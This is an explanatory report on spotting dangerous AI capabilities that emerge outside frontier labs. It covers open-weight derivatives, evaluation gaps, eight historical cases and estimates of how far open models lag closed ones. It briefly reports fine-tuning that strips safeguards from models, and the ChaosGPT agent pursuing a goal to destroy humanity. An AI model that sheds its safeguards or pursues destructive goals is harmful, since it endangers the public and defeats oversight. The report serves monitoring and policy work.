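# Early warning signs of dangerous AI capability emerging outside frontier labs

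## What counts as dangerous capability outside frontier labs

The most capable AI models come from a few companies, called frontier labs, which keep those models on their own servers. Before a release, these companies and some government institutes test whether the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could act outside human control. Anyone can download many other models, train them further and run them in private, and the people who do this range from hobbyists to large firms. Early warning here means noticing that a dangerous ability has appeared in these downloadable models, or soon will, while there is still time to act.

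A capability counts as dangerous when it would materially help a person cause severe harm, or would let an AI system cause such harm by itself. Testers concentrate on a few fields. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, covers chemistry and biology, cyber skills and the ability to work without supervision. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add large-scale persuasion. They also argue that once a model is public, its capability should be judged by a stricter standard, the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of it after modifying it, which may be more than it shows on the day of release.

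### Open weights and what people do with them

A model's weights are the billions or even trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. For example, a university with enough hardware can run DeepSeek's R1 without sending any questions to DeepSeek. People often call such models open source, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most developers publish the weights but not the training data or code.

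Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology images. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by merging several sets of released weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have also fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable safeguards.

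In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a small model might learn algebra from a larger model's worked solutions. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The stronger model can be closed, since the developer needs only its answers.

The other two terms, scaffold and inference compute, refer to things that can change while a model's weights stay the same. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model that makes mistakes on long sums will get them right once its scaffold passes them to a calculator. Inference compute is the computation used when someone runs a model, rather than when a developer trains it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives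 up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube", while one that first wrote out its reasoning considered a pencil and a candle before correctly choosing the coffee bean.

Small groups matter because all of this can be far cheaper than training a leading model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Why developers release weights, and why they cannot take them back

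Open weights do a great deal of good. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Open weights also help cyber defenders. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, reports that the team that won a US government contest in automated cyber defence had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Safety researchers benefit because they can study the weights directly, which closed models rarely allow. Only through this access did they learn how shallow a model's training to refuse harmful requests can be.

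In July 2026 a group of technology companies made the wider case for open models in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. Many of them sell or build on open models, so their support is unsurprising, but the argument that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' should be judged on its merits. Anthropic, a frontier lab, did not sign. According to Willison, its chief executive warned of misuse in cyber and biological attacks but said the company had never advocated a ban.

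Given these benefits, false alarms in monitoring do harm, because they can lead to needless restrictions that take tools away from the people who patch systems and study models.

Late alarms also do harm, because open-weight release is permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which slows casual misusers, but the copies on private machines remain.

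### What a frontier evaluation tests

A frontier evaluation is a test for dangerous capabilities that a developer or a government institute runs on a leading model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the labs' published commitments, says developers may run these tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put extra safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help with biological weapons.

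In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a complete run is evidence that a model could attack small, badly protected companies, but much weaker evidence that it could attack other targets.

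That is careful work, and it still leaves a large gap. A frontier evaluation covers one model, in one configuration, on one date.

The July result applies to Kimi K3 as Moonshot served it, and is weak evidence about a derivative that someone trains in October. Testers can partly address this by making and testing their own derivatives. When Casper and colleagues looked, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so before release. Thinking Machines has since done it for its model Inkling, fine-tuning versions to comply with harmful requests and then repeating the dangerous-capability tests. These versions were no more capable than open-weight models already in circulation. This is reassuring about derivatives that have lost their refusals, but less so about derivatives trained to be good at the dangerous task itself. OpenAI's work with gpt-oss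 was closer to testing that second kind.

Configuration matters because testers rarely see the most a model can do. Elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance, takes time and money. UK AISI states in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it made no special elicitation effort and probably underestimated the open models slightly. Hosting arrangements allowed only a selection of tests on Kimi K3, and the overall cyber rating rests on a single benchmark. A missing tool can also hide an ability completely. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew little about biological threats because its makers had filtered that material from the training data. It could still answer questions on the subject when given a relevant text, an ability that a test without documents would have missed.

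The date of a test matters because scaffolds improve and computation gets cheaper afterwards. Tse and colleagues recommend a new test whenever a developer materially changes the training data, the tools or the form of release. This is sound advice for changes the developer makes, but it doesn't help with changes that other people make on private machines.

### Spread, first appearance and use

Discussions of open-weight risk often conflate three different events. The first is spread, in which a capability already known at the frontier reaches open-weight models. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on UK AISI's shorter cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In biology, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on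 a test of practical laboratory knowledge, with open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot at about the same level. In such cases, the capability has already shown up in frontier evaluations, and observers have to work out when it will reach open models, chiefly by running the same tests on each new open release.

A capability is harder to spot when it first appears outside the frontier labs, before any frontier evaluation has found it. This might happen when someone combines specialised data with a good scaffold. No earlier closed-model result points to the capability, so the watcher has to look at its ingredients. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests some to check in models that nobody has yet assessed, including the training data, the development techniques and the likely scale of deployment. Casper and colleagues add the problem of "capability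 overhangs", latent abilities in a released model that a little fine-tuning or longer reasoning brings out. They consider these poorly understood.

The most capable models on UK AISI's cyber tests have always been closed, which is evidence against dangerous cyber capability appearing first outside frontier labs, at least in general-purpose models. But UK AISI tests only a few well-known releases, so it could easily miss an exception.

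Use is when someone does harm, and it need not involve an advanced capability. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Frontier evaluations would not detect this. Evidence of use comes from investigations, incident reports and, indirectly, closed services. Tse and colleagues propose studying abuse that companies can see on their own systems to infer what people do with comparable open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that without earlier tracking, misuse may be the first sign that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

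Confusing these events leads to practical mistakes. A ministry that has seen no attacks may conclude that a capability has not spread, even though it spread months ago and nobody has yet used it or been caught using it. Conversely, a ministry may be surprised by each strong open release, even though a closed model passed the same tests the previous winter.

### Who counts as outside

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are well-funded companies, not small actors. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, and its open releases include a trillion-parameter model. It has also acted much like a frontier lab, publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 only after vetted security partners had evaluated the model in controlled settings. These companies are outside the frontier labs only in the narrow sense that they do not make the leading closed models. They should be monitored because small actors build on their releases.

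Tse and colleagues sort those who build on such releases into four levels. Ordinary users run the models they find, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can rework a whole model and build agents around it, and the best-resourced actors can match the original developer. But once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user only has to download it, so monitoring that judges danger by the typical user's skill will underestimate it.

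When a frontier lab publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the model counts as outside the lab from that day. A scaffold that an outsider builds around a closed model also counts, because the lab's tests did not include it. But the lab can still see the traffic and close the account. Stolen weights would be like an open release that nobody had prepared for. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

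### Leading signals, lagging signals and lead time

A leading signal appears before the event it concerns, and a lagging signal appears after it. The same observation can be both, depending on the event, so the event has to be named. For example, if a model that is already downloadable scores high on a test of cyber capability, the score is a lagging signal of the capability's spread and a leading signal of its use.

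| Event | Leading signal | Lagging signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | A closed model passes a dangerous-capability test | A downloadable model passes the same test |
| First appearance | A project in a risky field gathers unusual data or adopts a new method | A derivative or scaffold succeeds where frontier models have failed |
| Use | A capable model becomes downloadable, or derivatives without safeguards multiply | Victims, investigators or companies report an incident |

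Lead time is the time between a signal becoming visible and the harm it warns of becoming possible or happening. UK AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders. Lead time tends to shrink as a signal becomes more certain. Defenders who took the closed models of February 2026 as a warning had about four months before GLM-5.2 matched them on the shorter cyber tasks, but they could not have known then which open model would do it, or when. The test of Kimi K3 gave direct evidence about a particular model, but UK AISI and CAISI published it on July 23 and Moonshot had promised the weights by July 27, which left defenders four days.

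## What earlier surprises from small groups show

Moonshot announced in advance when it would release Kimi K3's weights. Small groups seldom give such notice, but there were public signs before most of their past surprises. Eight cases from 2021 to October 2026, including one false alarm, show what an outsider could have seen, who did see it, how much warning it gave, and whether any test or rule at the time applied. In several cases, a large company supplied the model or the hardware, so the group was small only in headcount.

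### A drug company and a university team

In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss conference on science and arms control invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak. The company's scientists looked for medicines using a generative model, a program that proposes new molecules. For the conference they redirected it towards poisons. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, the model proposed tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours. They included known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the model predicted would be more toxic. Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the result in 2022 as a warning and withheld the operational detail.

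The methods and data had been visible for years. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, a paper on the conference series, says the company adapted algorithms it already had and used publicly available data. Even the company's own scientists wrote afterwards that the danger had never occurred to them before. They began to consider it because they were invited to speak at the conference, which often prompts speakers to think about how someone could misuse their work. Anyone monitoring for warning signs can do the same with little effort, by asking specialists in risky fields what their tools could do if someone used them to cause harm.

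*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* notes that long-standing restrictions cover the manufacture or possession of certain compounds and their precursors. They did not cover a program that only proposes structures. The restrictions still mattered, because turning a list of molecules into a weapon takes much more work. Nobody made or tested any of the candidates, so nobody knows how many of the new ones would have been as toxic as predicted. The experiment is strong evidence only that the computation was fast, taking less than a working day once someone had the model and the intent.

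The Alpaca project showed similar speed in language models. On February 24, 2023, Meta released Llama, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone leaked the weights, and anyone could download them. Llama could continue a piece of text but was poor at following instructions, which Willison (2023) called its biggest weakness. To fix this, eight Stanford researchers fine-tuned one of the smaller Llama models on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). They published their work 17 days after Meta's release, on March 13, and estimated that reproducing it would cost less than $600.

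Practitioners expected this. The technique for generating the examples had been public since December 2022, and anyone could pay to use OpenAI's model. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at the university, recalled that the race began as soon as Llama came out and that "somebody was going to be the first". The best early source for this case was a handful of developers' blogs. Willison predicted on March 11 that progress would accelerate once people could experiment with such models, and he analysed Alpaca in detail on the day it appeared.

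Meta's licence allowed only noncommercial research, but it did little in practice to restrain people with leaked copies. Meta had tested Llama for bias and toxic language, but those tests did not show what someone else's fine-tuning would add.

Alpaca's gains were less clear than the publicity suggested. Taori and colleagues reported that it behaved much like text-davinci-003, but their evaluation was preliminary and covered only single exchanges. Later researchers found that such imitations picked up a stronger model's style better than its knowledge. Alpaca was therefore weak evidence that cheap copies could match the capability of leading models, but good evidence that a small team could make a raw model far more usable within weeks and for very little money. The team later took its public demonstration offline, partly because of hosting costs, but it had already published the code.

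### Image generators and abuse imagery

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that ran on a good home computer. Within days journalists reported that people were using it to make sexual images of celebrities. Hobbyists then fine-tuned it, often for pornography, and shared the results. By June 2023 researchers at Stanford and the child-protection organisation Thorn had documented realistic child abuse imagery made with such models. That October the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes this material, reported on about 11,000 AI-generated images from one dark-web forum. It judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal.

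There were therefore about ten months of warning between the first reports of sexual misuse and the first thorough documentation of child abuse imagery. The actual warning was shorter, because offenders had certainly started before researchers documented what they were doing. Most of the derivatives were made by individuals working at home, who spent little beyond the price of a computer.

Frontier evaluations do not test for this kind of harm. British law already banned the images, however they were made, but it did not ban the models. In February 2025, two and a half years after Stable Diffusion's release, the government announced that it would outlaw AI tools designed to produce such material. Child-protection analysts, who were watching offenders' forums and had no particular interest in AI models, were the first specialists to notice. A team watching only model releases would have seen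 the number of derivative models grow but would have had no evidence of how people were using them.

### Two popular agents

Stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, work like public bookmarks. A sudden increase in a project's stars is among the easiest signals to monitor, and two agent projects show how to interpret such an increase.

On March 30, 2023, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small video game company, published Auto-GPT, a program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The model broke a goal into tasks, attempted one, checked the result and chose the next. Within about a month the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, and commentators were discussing AI that could run businesses by itself. One user named a copy ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful nuclear weapons and posted about its plans on Twitter. Users with ordinary goals often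 found that Auto-GPT repeated itself, lost track of what it had done and ran up a bill.

An existing test had pointed to the right answer. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center put early versions of the model in a simple scaffold and checked whether they could copy themselves and gather resources. The models were ineffective at this, and OpenAI published the finding on March 14, sixteen days before Auto-GPT appeared. The result could not settle the matter, because Richards might have built a much better scaffold, but it was far better evidence than the star count.

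OpenClaw had a similar rush of attention nearly three years later, when much better models were available. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version on November 24, 2025. It is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through messaging apps. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it took off after a post on the technology forum Hacker News in late January 2026. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (January 29, 2026) reported that the project had gathered over 85,000 stars and 11,500 forks (copies that other people make to modify) in about a week.

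OpenClaw was dangerous because users let it read and write files, browse the web and send emails on their behalf. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported that the security company Bitsight had observed more than 30,000 instances exposed to the open internet between January 27 and February 8. Both companies sell security services, and the count measures opportunities for attackers rather than damage. It does show that popularity was a fair signal of exposure. But popularity was a poor signal of ability in both projects, because ability depended on the model inside and how well the scaffold used it.

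Anyone who waited for OpenClaw's rush of stars had only days before tens of thousands of exposed installations were online. Studying the project in November would have given them two months, but they would first have had to pick it out from a great many similar ones. It was also awkward to track because it went through five names in under ten weeks, from Warelay to Clawdis, Clawdbot, Moltbot and finally OpenClaw. A watch list therefore needs to follow a project's code repository and developer as well as its name. Frontier evaluations had covered leading models that OpenClaw could run on, but not those models inside this scaffold with access to somebody's inbox. OpenClaw's open-source licence also let people modify and redistribute it.

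### DeepSeek-R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. It did about as well in mathematics and coding as o1, then OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, partly because investors feared that strong models would need fewer chips than they had assumed.

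Specialists had less reason to be surprised. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length brought large gains. On November 20, DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online, with benchmark scores close to those of OpenAI's, and said it intended to release an open version. In late December it published the weights of V3, the general model on which it built R1. DeepSeek itself had therefore given two months of public warning. The market reaction shows how little of this had reached people outside the field.

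DeepSeek was small only by comparison with its American rivals. The R1 paper lists about 200 contributors, and a hedge fund, High-Flyer, had paid for a large stock of chips. The company said the final training run for V3 cost about $5.6 million and later said the additional training for R1 cost about $294,000. These figures exclude salaries, failed experiments and hardware purchases, so another team starting from nothing could not have repeated the work for that money, although many readers took such figures as the price of building a leading model.

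CAISI published its formal evaluation of DeepSeek's models on September 30, 2025, more than eight months after DeepSeek released R1 for download. Compute-based rules gave no early warning either, because DeepSeek had trained R1 with less computation than the main legal thresholds.

### RSA records and rebuilt games

In two cases from the autumn of 2026, very small groups did work that had previously taken large collaborations. Both groups relied on AI from well-funded companies.

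RSA is a widely used encryption method. Its security rests on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that were multiplied to get it. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The record had stood since 2020, when a team factored the 250-digit RSA-250. That computation took about 2,700 core-years (years of work by a single processor core) and used tens of thousands of machines over a few months (Schneier 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*).

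On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition, the start-up that makes the coding agent Devin, factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. kjfriedo summarises Lu's technical account in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The main computation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000 at market prices. GPUs are chips also used to train and run AI models. Lu used a known algorithm and existing open-source software. Devin agents helped to rewrite that software for GPUs, tune its settings and organise the runs, and the cost of the most expensive stage fell about tenfold against the previous publicly known state of the art.

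Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896 using Anthropic's model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), which implies around 1,100 GPUs running at once. At the price of Lu's GPUs, that would cost roughly $900,000. Weis works at Anthropic. Lu used spare capacity in his company's clusters, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, says Weis also used idle GPUs. An independent programmer with the same skill and the same agents would have had to find the money for the computing. The records show that a project of this kind now needs very few people, but they are much weaker evidence of what people can do without a large company behind them.

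The record had public precursors. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* describes open-source software that factors numbers entirely on GPUs, and in July 2026 its developers used 64 GPUs on RSA-155, a much smaller challenge number. They used a different algorithm, and Lu may not have drawn on their work, but the general idea was public seven weeks before the record fell. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team that factored RSA-250, told Scientific American in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation and was "certainly feasible". He was giving an opinion about difficulty and did not say when it would be factored.

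The first press coverage then got the cause wrong. Lu had joked about using pencil and paper, and Scientific American reported that he had seemingly used no AI. His technical account followed on September 9. Anyone monitoring for warning signs who stopped at the first article would have missed the connection with coding agents, so it is better to leave the cause open until someone publishes the method.

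Encryption standards gave much more warning than any monitoring did. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit key offers 74 bits of security, meaning it takes roughly 2^74 steps to break. The usual minimum is 112 bits. American guidance had told government agencies to stop using 1,024-bit keys by the end of 2013, and keys today are normally 2,048 bits or longer. Ivezic reports that Weis said after his result that many organisations with data-centre GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys. Anyone who followed the guidance had stopped using those keys more than twelve years earlier. The people who set key lengths had left a wide margin for progress they could not predict, and that margin was enough for this kind of attack.

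Video game hobbyists had a more direct signal. They practise decompilation, reconstructing readable source code from a finished program. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, the new code must compile into exactly the original program. The skill matters for security because attackers and defenders both study software whose source code they lack. Since 2024 the site decomp.dev had displayed progress bars for these projects, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*.

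Encounter, the pseudonymous administrator of a video game reverse engineering site, announced on October 15, 2026, that the site was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports Encounter's account of what had changed. A moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, but with recent closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, anyone with a subscription could produce a basic working port (a version for another machine). Good work still needed human guidance and code review, but people were taking unfinished volunteer projects and racing to complete them with AI, and the community had broken down. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that some decompilation groups had given up by November.

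This case had a better warning signal than any of the others, because a public site had measured progress on a difficult technical task, project by project, for two years. The signal failed when it would have been most useful. Encounter could no longer distinguish projects led by people from those done by AI, and then the index closed. Anyone who relies on volunteers' data for monitoring should save regular copies and identify a substitute source. Because the ability came from closed models, the labs' own cyber tests had a chance of detecting it before release, but they could not have shown how quickly hobbyists would use it.

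### The pattern across the cases

In most of these cases, the ingredients had been public for weeks or years and the final step was short: six hours for the molecules, 17 days for Alpaca, about two weeks for RSA-260 and ten days for RSA-896. Most of the lead time therefore came before the project began. Watching for new datasets, methods and base models gives more warning than watching for finished projects, although it can't show who will combine them or when.

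The first people to understand what was happening usually worked in the affected field. Developers anticipated Alpaca, child-protection analysts found the abuse imagery, and people who decompile software noticed the change in their own projects. General news coverage came later and was less accurate.

The results also differ in how easy they were to check. A single division confirms a factor of RSA-260, and a computer can compare a rebuilt game with the original. Those claims held up. Auto-GPT, Alpaca and the toxic molecules had no equally easy and decisive check, and public discussion of all three went well beyond the evidence. A sensible monitoring team would act quickly on claims it can verify and fund proper tests of those it cannot. Fast progress is also more likely in fields with automatic checks, because an AI agent can keep trying until it passes.

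Most of the cases ended in a demonstration or a release rather than in harm. The lead times in the table therefore run from the signal to the demonstration or release, except where noted.

| Case | Who, and at what cost | Useful public signal | Lead time | Tests and rules at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic molecules, 2021 | One small company; under six hours of computing | Public data and published methods | Years from the ingredients; hours from intent | Controls on chemicals, none on the model |
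| Alpaca, 2023 | Eight researchers; under $600, using Meta's and OpenAI's models | Release of Llama | 17 days | A research licence; tests for bias and toxic language |
| Abuse imagery, 2022–23 | Individuals with home computers | Sexual misuse within days of release | About ten months to documented harm | Images illegal in Britain, models legal |
| Auto-GPT, 2023 | One developer, using OpenAI's model | Over 100,000 stars in about a month | None: false alarm | A test of GPT-4 had found little autonomous ability |
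| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | About 200 people; millions of dollars, with a hedge fund's chips | Preview of the model | Two months | First US government evaluation eight months after release |
| OpenClaw, 2025–26 | One developer at first, using existing models | First release, then a rush of stars | Two months from release to mass use; days from the rush to exposure | Tests covered models, not this scaffold |
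| RSA records, 2026 | One named person each; about $414,000 for the first, on company hardware | GPU factoring software | Seven weeks, with only a loose connection | Guidance had long required longer keys |
| Rebuilt games, 2026 | Hobbyists with subscriptions to closed models | Public progress bars | Unclear, since the bars mixed human and AI work | Labs' cyber tests; copyright law unclear |

These eight cases are a biased sample, because people remember surprises and forget the projects that looked just as promising and came to nothing. Auto-GPT is in the table only because it failed publicly. The table can therefore suggest what to look at, but it can't show how often a signal would be a false alarm. Suppose a burst of activity on GitHub preceded six of the next eight surprises, but 2,000 projects a year had a similar burst and only six of them mattered. An alarm set off by these bursts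 would be wrong 997 times in 1,000.

Hindsight also makes the signals look clearer than they were. Paderborn's software seems like a precursor because a record fell seven weeks later, but in July it was one of many pieces of specialist code. The sample also leaves out secret successes. Urbina, Lu and Weis all announced what they had done, while someone who meant harm would have kept quiet, so lead times against such a person may be shorter than these. Better figures would come from recording each signal when it appears, along with what it is supposed to predict and by when, and later counting how many of those predictions failed.

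## How long frontier capabilities take to reach open-weight models

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Unlike most warning signs, it indicates roughly when a capability will arrive. If the best open models have recently been four months behind, and a closed model passes a dangerous-capability test in April, an open model may pass it around August. Several groups estimated the lag in 2026, and their figures range from about four months to ten. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each group measured, so a monitoring team should know how an estimate was made before planning around it.

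### Measuring the lag

The evaluator starts by choosing tasks that represent the ability, such as breaking into a simulated network. Open and closed models then attempt the same tasks under the same budget, usually a cap on tokens and attempts. A larger budget can raise a model's score substantially. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks they complete half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 3 hours. When the researchers gave it 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, its score rose to 10.5 hours. If only one of two models got the larger budget, the gap between their scores would mostly reflect the budget rather than ability.

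The evaluator then finds the earliest closed model that did at least as well as the open one, and subtracts its release date from the open model's. For example, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short cyber tasks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, which gives a lag of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

The lag should be measured to the day people can download the open model's weights, which may be later than the day the developer first offers the model online. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27, so using the first date would make the lag up to 11 days too short. The starting date also needs care, because the developer of a closed model may announce it long before the public can use it, or may never offer it to the public.

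This procedure measures how long ago closed models first had the ability that open models have just acquired. A defender wants to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. The two intervals are about equal if closed models improve steadily, but they can differ a lot after a sudden jump.

### Putting different tests on one scale

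Often no single benchmark has been run on every model, because old benchmarks become too easy and evaluators rarely run new ones on old models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) handles this with item response theory, a statistical method from human exams that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together.

Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model completes the task is:

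p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where p is the probability of success, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A given advantage in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI's charts use a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds. If one model succeeds at a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher should succeed ten times for every failure, or about 91% of the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results.

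The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. Suppose model A passes 75% of the tasks on an old test and model B passes 50%. On a newer, harder test, B passes 20% and model C passes 50%. If the tasks within each test are about equally difficult, A's odds of passing a task on the old test are three times B's, which puts A 191 points above B. On the newer test, C's odds are four times B's, which puts C 241 points above B. C is therefore about 50 points stronger than A. CAISI fitted its scale for general ability to 15 benchmarks and 35 models.

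The formula gives each model a single ability score for everything the scale covers. That score will be misleading for a model that is unusually good at one kind of task, for instance because its developer trained it heavily on hacking exercises. CAISI's separate scale for cyber helps, but a model can still be much better at finding flaws in programs than at exploiting them, or the reverse.

### Estimates from 2026

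UK AISI's July estimate used 70 short cyber tasks at four difficulty levels. The easiest 18 require only a general technical background, while the hardest 8 usually require at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with 2.5 million tokens for each attempt. GLM-5.2 kept up with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at all four levels, which is better evidence of a match than equal average scores would be. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

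The 32-step simulated network showed longer lags. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when new. UK AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. UK AISI gives the networks less weight because it has only a few of them and a model may stall either from lacking the hacking skill or from losing track of a long task. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown lags of 6 to 10 months.

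The models also differed widely in price at equal token budgets. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus 4.5 run would cover about 70 V4-Pro runs. If the evaluators had equalised spending instead of tokens, the lag would probably have been shorter, at least on tasks where repeated attempts help.

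CAISI used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was closest to that of Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure more credible. In general ability, GLM-5.2 was closest to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months in general ability since January, up from three months in Epoch's October 2025 estimate. The individual scores are uncertain. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scores 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Matching it to Gemini 3 Pro gives a lag of five months, but its confidence interval runs from 148 to 159, which covers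 everything from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. The models' intervals have similar shapes, so some of the error probably affects all of them alike, which makes the comparison more reliable than that range suggests. Even so, the change from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

Epoch AI also has a cyber index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them test how well a model builds exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind frontier models in cyber capabilities.

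An analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on a web forum suggests that the measured lag depends more on the benchmark than on the field. Open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions. The most likely explanation is that developers of open models have trained, deliberately or not, on the public questions or very similar ones. Some of the difference may also come from hosting, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower a model's score without anyone noticing.

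| Source | What it compared | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, simulated network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber scale | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general scale | 6 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5, length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
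| Edwards and Emberson | Leading open models, general index, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Forum analysis | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Forum analysis | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

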